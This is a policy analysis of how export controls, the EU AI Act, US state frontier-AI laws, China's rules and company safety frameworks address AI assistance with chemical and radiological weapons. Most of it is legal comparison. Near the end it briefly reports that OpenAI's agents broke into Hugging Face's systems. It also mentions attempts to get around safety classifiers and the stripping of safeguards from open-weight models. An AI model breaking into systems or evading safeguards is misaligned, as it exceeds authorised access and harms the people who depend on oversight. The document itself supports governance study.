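### Know-how that crosses a border

Lawyers use the term "intangible technology transfer" for the export of controlled know-how as data, software or advice. Global Sanctions, a legal information site, describes controlled technology as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use controlled goods or software. It can be a design, a formula or a research paper. Sending it abroad by email, explaining it on a video call or letting someone download it can each count as an export.

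American law goes further and treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. This rule is probably why OpenAI limits one of its testing jobs to "U.S. persons".

The word "specific" excludes a great deal of information from control, including general chemistry, even if a weapon maker would need to know it. Information about a listed precursor is controlled only if it contributes directly to producing that precursor or to another listed activity.

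The other large exclusion covers information in the public domain, which generally means information available to anyone without restrictions on passing it on. Requiring a licence to export a textbook that foreigners can buy would be pointless, and governments also want to protect scientific publishing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) have one section on published technology and software and another on fundamental research, broadly meaning research whose results the scientists intend to share. Many university chemistry models would qualify under one or both sections. However, researchers do not always know where the limits are. UNODA reports that at a conference in Albania in May 2026, the country's deputy defence minister acknowledged that export controls were still poorly understood in the region.

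### Three ways to supply the same knowledge

Suppose a company in the United States or the EU has software that can suggest how to make a toxic chemical. It could let a foreign user question a chatbot that runs on the company's servers, sell access to a specialised chemistry program through a website, or publish a model's weights (its trained parameters).

| | Chatbot answers a foreign user | Chemistry tool sold online | Open-weight model published |
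|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses the border | Text | A predicted structure, property or production route | The model itself |
| Licence in the ordinary case | No | No | No |
| Licence without any known weapons purpose | Possibly, if an answer contains unpublished technology for a listed item | Possibly, for similar output or if the software itself is listed | Not if the release meets the public-domain test |
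| Licence if the company knows of a chemical weapons purpose | Probably | Probably | Unclear |
| Main legal dispute | Whether an answer built from public facts is itself public | Whether remote access is an export | Whether conditions on use defeat the public-domain exclusion |

Most chatbot answers need no licence because they repeat or explain public information. The rule is harder to apply when a model combines scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. A developer would argue that every part was already public, so the answer is too. A regulator could reply that the legal test is whether the particular information is available, and that a worked-out procedure is different from the many papers it draws on. The regulator's argument is stronger when the model has solved a problem that the papers left open than when it has only summarised them.

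A developer also has trouble seeking a licence in advance, because an exporter normally applies for a known item and a known recipient. A chatbot produces the text seconds before sending it, often to someone the company knows only by an email address. Filters can block suspect questions, but they don't give the company a way to seek a licence before answering.

The chemistry tool raises the same issue about its output, and another about access. If a foreign customer uses a program on an American server without downloading it, the program has arguably not left the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a similar view in a 2009 opinion on cloud computing, which treated the supply of remote computing power as a service and not an export. The EU's regulation seems broader, since its definition of export includes making software or technology available in electronic form to people outside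 the Union. Lawyers can still argue about whether a program is made available to customers who receive only its results.

This dispute rarely matters for now, because ordinary programs for planning chemical synthesis do not appear by name on the main control lists. It would matter a good deal if governments listed them. A seller that also advises a customer on how to produce a listed precursor may be providing controlled technical assistance, whether or not the software is listed.

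Publishing a model's weights has the largest effect but faces the least export control. American and European controls generally do not cover models that are freely available online, because they count as published or public-domain material. A company might therefore need a licence to send an unpublished model to one laboratory abroad, but not to publish it online for anyone to download.

Many open-weight licences forbid certain uses or require large companies to ask permission, so a strict regulator might say that these models are not available without restriction. The usual answer is that the exclusion concerns restrictions on whether people can pass information on, not on how they use it. In an older dispute over military technical data, the State Department has said that a person needs approval before making such data public, while critics reply that requiring permission to publish violates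 the US Constitution's protection of free speech. If a model's weights held detailed, unpublished data on chemical agents, both sides would first have to decide whether weights are technical data at all.

The law is much stricter when a company has actual knowledge of a customer's weapons work. If it learns that a foreign customer is building a chemical weapon and keeps answering that customer's questions, it risks breaking the American restrictions on support, even if every answer contains only public information. A company that publishes a model usually has no particular customer to know about.

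### Cloud laboratories

Cloud laboratories complicate export control because the customer and the chemicals can be in different countries. If a foreign customer has an American laboratory make a substance, that alone is not an export. Shipping the substance abroad would need a licence if it were listed, and sending back only the results might need one too, if they amounted to unpublished technology for a listed item. A customer in the United States who sends a controlled production method to a foreign laboratory is the exporter, even though no border official will see the transfer.

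Export rules can help control shipments abroad, since a laboratory has to know where it is sending a product. They do not apply to customers in the laboratory's own country, so the criminal laws and domestic controls that the CWC and Resolution 1540 require must cover those customers.

### American controls on model weights

In January 2025 the United States became the first country to add AI model weights to its export control list. The rule, part of the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that few if any models had then passed. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to most countries, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and close allies.

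The rule never applied in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It is unclear whether any later rule has restored a specific control on weights. Without one, the ordinary lists, sanctions and catch-all rules apply to closed weights but mostly not to published ones.

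Even in full force, the control would have done little to limit the help AI gives people making chemical weapons. It classified models by the computing power used to train them, which does not directly measure their knowledge of toxic chemicals, and many specialised chemistry models are far smaller than those it covered. It also restricted copies of a model's weights but not its answers, so a foreign user could still have asked a chatbot in California questions.

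On the day it abandoned the framework, the Commerce Department issued guidance that addresses weapons more directly. It warned that a cloud provider may need a licence to supply computing power for training an AI model to customers from China and other countries under US arms embargoes, if the provider knows the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider without that knowledge would not need a licence under the guidance, even if the finished model proved very good at designing nerve agents.

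## National and regional laws that bind AI developers

Export controls mostly depend on what a company knows about a particular customer, but a newer group of laws requires developers of the largest models to look for dangerous abilities before anyone has misused them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each adopted such a law since 2024. All four laws cover chemical and radiological weapons, but only as one danger among several, and none lists what a model may or may not explain about them. China deals with the subject mainly in a non-binding framework.

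### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly a risk that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models and could affect public health, safety or security on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can add other similarly capable models.

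Article 55 requires companies that provide these models to test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The Act mentions chemical and radiological risks in recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, but not in the articles themselves. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. Even so, a developer that never tested its models for chemical weapons knowledge would struggle to argue that it had assessed their systemic risks. Radiological weapons get less consistent attention. A Commission press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives chemical and biological weapons as examples of the danger but leaves out radiological ones. The omission has no legal effect, since the recital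 names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### The Code of Practice

Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. It lists four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess, starting with CBRN. The CBRN entry covers accidents as well as attacks. It applies when a model makes a weapon much easier to design, develop, acquire, release or use, or makes the result much worse. Including acquisition matters for radiological weapons because getting hold of a source is the hardest step.

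For each risk, a signatory describes how the harm might happen, tests the model and estimates the danger. It then uses criteria it wrote beforehand to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the signatory adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Because signatories write their own criteria, two of them could accept different levels of chemical risk and both follow the Code.

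The Code sets stricter requirements for how companies test. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as a realistic attacker could, and check whether users can get around the safeguards. The testing team must know the subject as well as software. The Code suggests a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field as evidence, which is close to what Anthropic asked for in its March job advertisement.

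Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They also send the Office a report on each model. The Act requires the Office to keep this material confidential.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Only signatories must always assess the four risks, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a requirement for providers in general. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, show by other means that they do.

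### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The text, available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, the first of which is giving someone expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

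The threshold of 50 people leaves out much of what the CWC covers. The poisoning of Alexei Navalny involved a chemical weapon under the treaty, but a model that helped with a similar poisoning would not meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk. The alternative threshold of $1 billion in damage probably matters more for radiological weapons, because a dirty bomb might kill few people but contaminate a business district badly enough to cause that much damage.

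SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. This resembles the public-domain rule in export law, except that the information must be available from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A company therefore cannot defend its chatbot by pointing out that a rival's gives the same answer.

The exclusion could decide a case like the chemical part of the trial by Gupta and colleagues, where the model's help was often expert-level but not materially better than a search engine's. A developer with this result could argue that the model had only repeated public information. That argument would be weaker if the model had also helped users apply the information, for example by working out why a step had failed, because the exclusion mentions only information.

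The main duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it decides when a model is dangerous, how it reduces the risk and how it uses outside assessors. With every new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

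The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 does not require developers to mitigate the risks they find. The group is right that the law sets no minimum level of safety. But a company must follow its own framework, so it can face a penalty for breaking a promise to add safeguards. It can also weaken that promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Even if Anthropic's commitment to pause development had been part of such a framework, the company could have dropped it without permission.

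A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This may be the law's most useful provision for reducing chemical weapons risk. A company would break the law if it published a reassuring summary that its own tests contradicted, even if it had promised very little in its framework.

### New York and Illinois

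New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk explains that Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), she signed the changes on 27 March 2026.

New York's amended RAISE Act, printed in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and California's size thresholds. The frameworks the two states require differ slightly, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

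New York's larger additions concern supervision. Large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their owners before operating a frontier model in the state, and they pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The office can also write rules, including new requirements to report or publish safety information. It could therefore ask for chemical and radiological test results without a new statute, if it judged that this would help safety and transparency.

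The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also repeats California's definition. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and that Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring an independent audit. Each large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

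The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law. It checks whether the company complied, not whether the model is safe. It would check that a developer ran the chemical tests its framework promised, but it need not employ anyone able to judge the quality of those tests. The law requires auditors to have experience with specialists in frontier-model safety but does not require experience with weapons specialists.

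Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because the leading developers will operate in all three states. That seems right for the largest companies, although Congress could override all three laws.

### China's framework

A Chinese national standards committee issued the country's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework warns that AI could help people without expertise to design, make and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It does not treat radiological weapons as a separate category. The first version recommended keeping sensitive data about these weapons out of training material, which neither the AI Act nor the American laws specifically require.

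None of the framework is binding in itself. Regulators could make parts of it compulsory by writing them into regulations or mandatory standards.

China's binding rules are mostly in the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and forbid content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, but do not name chemical or radiological weapons. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. Providers that find someone using a service for illegal activity must act against the user and report it to the authorities. A Chinese company that caught a customer planning a chemical attack would therefore have to report it, which the American frontier AI laws do not require.

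### The rules compared

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only with revenue over $500 million | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As California | Framework: nobody, as a legal duty. Interim Measures: public generative AI services |
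| Are the weapons named? | Only implied in the articles; both named in a recital and the Code | Both named | Both named | Both named | Framework: chemical only. Interim Measures: neither |
| What must be assessed | Systemic risks; for signatories, always including CBRN | Catastrophic risks, against the company's own thresholds | As California | As California, plus a yearly audit of compliance | Security of services that could influence public opinion |
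| Who sees the results | The AI Office, in confidence | The public, in summary; the Office of Emergency Services, for risks from internal use | The public, in summary; the new state office, for risks from internal use | As California, but with the state emergency agency; also the auditor | The internet regulator |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Framework: none. Interim Measures: set by other laws |
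| Start date | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | Framework September 2024; Interim Measures August 2023 |

The laws differ more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million under the European law and up to $1 million per violation under California's. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the laws on frontier models give victims no new right to compensation, though they may have claims under ordinary liability law.

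### Do these laws address weapons testing?

In April 2026, Sofi wrote that none of the European, Californian or New York requirements "specifically addresses the weapons-domain evaluations" that Anthropic and OpenAI were hiring people to run. He described the existing duty as publishing a risk framework. Whether he is right depends on whether a law should require companies to publish information about their tests, report them to a regulator or show them to weapons experts.

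California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessment results, and its definition of catastrophic risk names chemical and radiological weapons. But the law doesn't require companies to report on the two separately, so a company could publish one brief conclusion for all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Readers might then learn that a model had passed, but not how it did on nerve agents or radioactive sources. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security.

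The American laws are weak on reporting to regulators. Large developers must send confidential summaries to a state agency, normally every three months, but these cover only risks from the company's internal use of its models. A test of what a customer could learn about chemical weapons belongs in the public summary instead. If the company redacts part of that document, California requires it to keep the full version for five years but does not expressly require it to show the state. The EU's arrangement is closer to what Sofi wants, since the Code specifically covers CBRN risk and the AI Office receives a report on each signatory's models. Sofi mentions the AI Act but not the Code, which deals with these tests most directly.

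Sofi's criticism is strongest on disclosure to weapons experts. None of the laws requires a developer to give its results to the OPCW, the IAEA or a national weapons laboratory. In New York, the information goes to a department that mainly supervises banks and insurers. The Illinois emergency agency is better suited to radiological risk because it also licenses radioactive material in the state, but the law does not require its radiation specialists to read the summaries.

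Regulators can bring in experts. New York's office may pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but neither is required to do so.

The laws also give some protection to the people doing the tests, whom companies can overrule or dismiss, as Sofi points out. California and Illinois forbid developers from retaliating against staff responsible for handling these risks who report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. A chemical weapons specialist at Anthropic would probably qualify for this protection. It helps when an employee believes something is seriously wrong, but it does not give outside experts regular access to the results.

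### What falls between the laws

The size thresholds leave out smaller developers. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise annually on whether to update the definitions. Even a company that trains a model above 10^26 operations is exempt from most of the duties in all three states if its revenue is below $500 million. It must still publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but only large developers face penalties for breaking those rules. EU law has no revenue threshold, so it could cover such a company fully.

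Most specialised chemistry models fall outside all four laws. The American definitions cover only models "designed for generality of output", and the European duties apply to general-purpose models. A program that predicts toxicity does one kind of task and usually uses far less computing power than the laws' thresholds. The drug-discovery software that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals redirected towards nerve agents ran on the firm's own server, and none of these laws would have required the firm to assess it. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

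A lower computing threshold would cover many harmless general models but still leave out a chemistry program that fails the test of generality. A law aimed at chemical risk would have to apply to programs based on what they can do or what data they were trained on.

The laws are more relevant to automated laboratories when a general-purpose model controls the equipment. The Code lists a model's ability to control physical systems, and its access to them, among the possible sources of systemic risk. A signatory that planned to connect its model to laboratory robots would therefore have reason to test the two together. The Code places no duties on laboratory owners or on developers of specialised control software.

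Some open-weight models from abroad are large enough for the rules to cover, but enforcing the rules is difficult. The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and providers of models with systemic risk keep their duties even if they publish the weights. But the Commission has limited means of forcing a company with no staff or assets in Europe to cooperate. It can order a provider to withdraw a model, but it cannot erase copies that people have already downloaded. Someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model probably does not count as a frontier developer under the American laws, because doing so takes only a small fraction of the computing power used to build the model.

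These laws mostly exclude military use. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The American laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. That exclusion would not cover work on a nerve agent for use as a weapon, because the CWC and federal law forbid it. The exclusion may be wider for radiological weapons, because no treaty bans governments from developing them.

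The laws in all three states also leave a gap in reporting, because they treat a chemical or radiological case as a critical safety incident only when harm results from a catastrophic risk. If a developer catches a user seeking help with a chemical weapon and closes the account, these laws do not require it to tell anyone. The OPCW's working group wanted authorities to look for this kind of warning sign. The EU's Code goes a little further by having signatories consider near misses when they review their risks, but that review does not itself alert the police.

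### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, fine a company and order it to reduce a serious risk. In the first year of the duties, the Commission could work with companies but not fine them. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so some widely used systems are not yet subject to the full rules.

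It is unclear whether the Commission has opened a formal case over chemical or radiological risk since August, or whether California's attorney general has sought any penalty under SB 53. Cases under the New York and Illinois laws cannot begin before 2027. The public may learn little about compliance from the absence of fines, since much of what regulators receive is confidential. California's emergency office must publish its first anonymised account of safety incidents in 2027, followed by New York in 2028 and Illinois by January 2029.

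## The rules companies set for themselves

Both the European Code and the American laws rely on safety frameworks that developers write themselves, so each company decides much of what it must do about chemical and radiological weapons. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, before any law required one. OpenAI followed within months, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, followed in May 2024.

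### From threat model to release

The frameworks use different terms but follow a similar sequence. A company starts with a threat model, a description of who might use its AI to cause harm and how. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google looked for situations in which Gemini 3 Pro could plausibly help attackers enough to increase the expected harm on a severe scale.

The company then decides which dangers to follow closely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for this: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few of the past chemical plots that Gupta and colleagues counted came near this scale.

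For each danger, the company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could give a person with basic technical training meaningful help that would let them create a known threat. It reaches the lower of two thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain these weapons and use them, and the damage could be catastrophic.

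Companies then evaluate their models, usually with quick automated tests first and slower studies with human experts afterwards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, explains that some quick tests can rule out a dangerous ability but cannot confirm one. OpenAI also treats the result of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

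Anthropic has had trouble with this step. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. Stronger models come out before longer studies can finish. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post announcing the policy's February revision, calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Both companies report that when they were unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, they acted as if it had.

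A model that reaches the threshold gets extra safeguards. At Anthropic, these include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and protection against theft of the model's weights. The company can exempt trusted users from the classifiers, which would help a chemist working on defence against nerve agents.

Finally, each company decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If their case for release rests largely on the model adding little to the risk from other companies' models, they also need approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Helen King of Google DeepMind said in Axios' *Google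 bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that her company would not launch a model that had reached a critical level without appropriate safeguards, and that no model had reached that level. No government or treaty body has a vote on release at any of the three companies.

In August, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. These changes respond mainly to models acting on their own, and it is unclear whether the rewrite will change how OpenAI handles the risk of chemical or radiological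 weapons.

### Chemical and radiological risk in five frameworks

None of the five companies below sets a separate threshold for chemical weapons, and radiological weapons get even less attention. The entries for Meta and xAI describe the 2025 versions of their rules, which they may have revised since.

| Company and framework | Is chemical risk tracked apart from biological? | Is radiological risk tracked? |
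|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | No, the two share thresholds | No threshold |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | No, and biological tests serve as the indicator for both | Only as a subject for research, together with nuclear |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | No, both belong to a single CBRN category | By name, within the same category |
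| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | No, the two share a category | No |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | No, though some test questions are specific to chemistry | Named among the uses to prevent, but the tests concern biology and chemistry |

OpenAI builds safeguards against both chemical and biological weapons but gives priority to biological tests because, it says, a biological attack could be worse. That ranking is reasonable, since a disease, unlike a poison, can spread from person to person. But severity is a weaker reason for using biological tests to judge chemical ability. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, a far larger share of the model's chemical help than of its biological help was at expert level, which suggests that a model could become dangerous in chemistry while its biology scores still looked reassuring.

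The higher thresholds fit chemical weapons even less well. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes a model that can run laboratory equipment through the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. A model that did the same for a nerve agent would not meet that part of the definition. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns novel "chemical and biological weapons", but the company says in a footnote that it has in mind events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. It is hard to imagine a chemical weapon causing that much harm, so in practice Anthropic has only one chemical threshold.

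Both companies address the law's lower thresholds in documents other than their best-known policies. OpenAI's governance framework uses casualty and damage thresholds close to California's, and Anthropic has a separate compliance framework. Readers need these documents to see how either company treats a medium-sized chemical attack.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to AGORA's summary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. The current thresholds mention only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's post about the February revision does not explain why they omit radiological weapons.

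OpenAI lists "Nuclear and Radiological" as a research category, meaning that it studies these dangers but does not yet measure them for every major release. OpenAI justifies this in its governance framework by saying that making a working nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, specialised equipment and fissile material, and that nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. These are good reasons for treating nuclear weapons differently, but most do not apply to a dirty bomb, which needs no fissile material. OpenAI promises more work on both dangers with national security officials.

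Gupta and colleagues found a narrow radiological uplift in written plans. This is a reason to test for it routinely, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not committed to doing so in their main frameworks.

Google DeepMind has the most inclusive written policy. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* covers help with developing, preparing or carrying out any of the four kinds of attack, and the April 2026 version keeps them under one heading. However, a shared heading does not show how much testing each kind receives. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the April version an improvement overall, but finds that it still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

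### The specialists and their government partners

Job advertisements from 2026 give some idea of who carries out these policies. Anthropic sought a policy manager in March and enforcement analysts, who work closer to users, in July. One analyst post covers radiological and nuclear harms, and another covers chemicals and explosives. Axios reports that the analyst jobs pay in the middle to upper $200,000s and that analysts must be able to think like someone trying to avoid detection. OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks.

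Anthropic was thus hiring a radiological specialist for a danger that has no threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The hiring is consistent with that policy, which covers only the risks Anthropic considers catastrophic, because a separate Usage Policy forbids customers to seek help with any of these weapons. The specialist can have a customer's account closed, but a worrying result in a radiological test would not automatically require stronger safeguards under the scaling policy, although a worrying chemical result would.

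Few governments can match these salaries. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* notes that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government, so the expertise is concentrated in the companies. For nuclear weapons, however, governments hold the classified knowledge and companies need their help.

Anthropic developed its classifier to meet that need. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, had been testing Claude since 2024. The agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from ordinary ones. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, which it then tested on artificial conversations. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests. The arrangement suits both sides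 because the company does not have to hand over its customers' conversations and the agency does not have to share its secrets with every developer. A similar list for radioactive sources or toxic chemicals seems feasible, and the OPCW's working group has already proposed indicators for chemical misuse.

Google told Axios that it had built more than 15 partnerships in a year with governments, researchers and biosecurity organisations. The inclusion of biosecurity organisations suggests that the emphasis was on disease. Like Anthropic, Google gives trusted partners access that the public does not have.

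### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Before 2026, under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to release a model only if the model's abilities were well below the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. If it could not put those safeguards in place, it would pause.

The revision of 24 February 2026 replaced this pledge with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second covers what it believes the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. The company also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and to issue a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It will grade itself on the goals but does not treat them as firm commitments.

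The company's main reason is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company adds that its thresholds had proved harder to judge than expected, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could build some of the strongest safeguards alone.

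OpenAI makes a similar argument. Its 2025 framework already allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and two months later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. Safeguards can also require more computing even without a pause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

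The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that began at Oxford, accepted Anthropic's diagnosis but used it to criticise the company. In the passages that Sofi quotes, the Centre argues that a company which blames a collective action problem ought to press for stronger regulation. It found that Anthropic was taking some steps in this direction but that its efforts "lag behind what its own logic suggests". The July version of the policy clearly endorses third-party supervision of all frontier developers in principle, stating that it is probably the best way to carry out the industry list. But writing this in a company policy takes much less effort than lobbying for a law that would bind the company.

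The revision changed less in practice for chemical weapons than the headlines suggested. Anthropic activated its stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, and in the first list it commits to maintaining or improving them whatever its rivals do. It had also found these protections affordable. The dropped pledge would have mattered more for future models that needed safeguards nobody had yet built.

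Under what remains of its pledge, Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model if the company has a clear lead over its competitors, or if those competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Anthropic defines "highly capable" by a model's ability to automate AI research, so neither promise covers a model that is unusually good at designing poisons but not at AI research. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and its current policy says it would strongly consider doing so.

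The same definition limits outside review. Anthropic must bring in an independent reviewer when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information readers would need to judge it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Otherwise, the company could remove its chemical test results from a report on public safety grounds without showing them to any outsider, though it would have to disclose the removal.

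### Promises made jointly

If the problem is collective action, joint promises ought to work better than separate ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all five in the table, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The commitments do not list particular weapons. Ministers at the summit issued a separate statement that cited helping someone acquire or use chemical or biological weapons as an example of a severe risk, but did not mention radiological weapons.

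The Seoul promise is close to the one Anthropic removed from its own policy in 2026, and the new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise. The main weakness of the Seoul commitments is that each company sets its own thresholds, which Anthropic could point out in its defence. The commitments include no complaints procedure and no penalty.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, which reported the signing, said the companies will "self-police". The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The accord's value against chemical and radiological misuse would depend on whether the auditors examine weapons tests and employ anyone qualified to judge them, which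 is unclear.

### The argument over self-regulation

Sofi argues that AI companies are building a private system of arms control. In his view, specialists such as Anthropic's policy manager do the work of inspectors who verify compliance with a treaty. These specialists answer to a chief executive and a board in a competitive market, not to governments as treaty inspectors do. Sofi expects such arrangements to weaken under commercial pressure unless someone outside supervises them, and he treats Anthropic's revision as a sign that this has begun. He criticizes the structure but accepts that the specialists are probably capable people doing important work.

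Comparing company specialists to inspectors is a little generous to the companies. An OPCW inspector checks what someone else has declared, while a company specialist tests the employer's own product before the employer sells it. The specialist's job is closer to that of a safety engineer at a chemical plant, who does useful work but doesn't replace government inspectors.

Sofi also claims that governments have no specialists with comparable technical depth. This is too strong for nuclear weapons, as the work on the classifier shows, and Britain and the United States both have institutes that test AI models. The claim is fairer for chemical weapons, where the OPCW has the expertise but no access to the companies' results.

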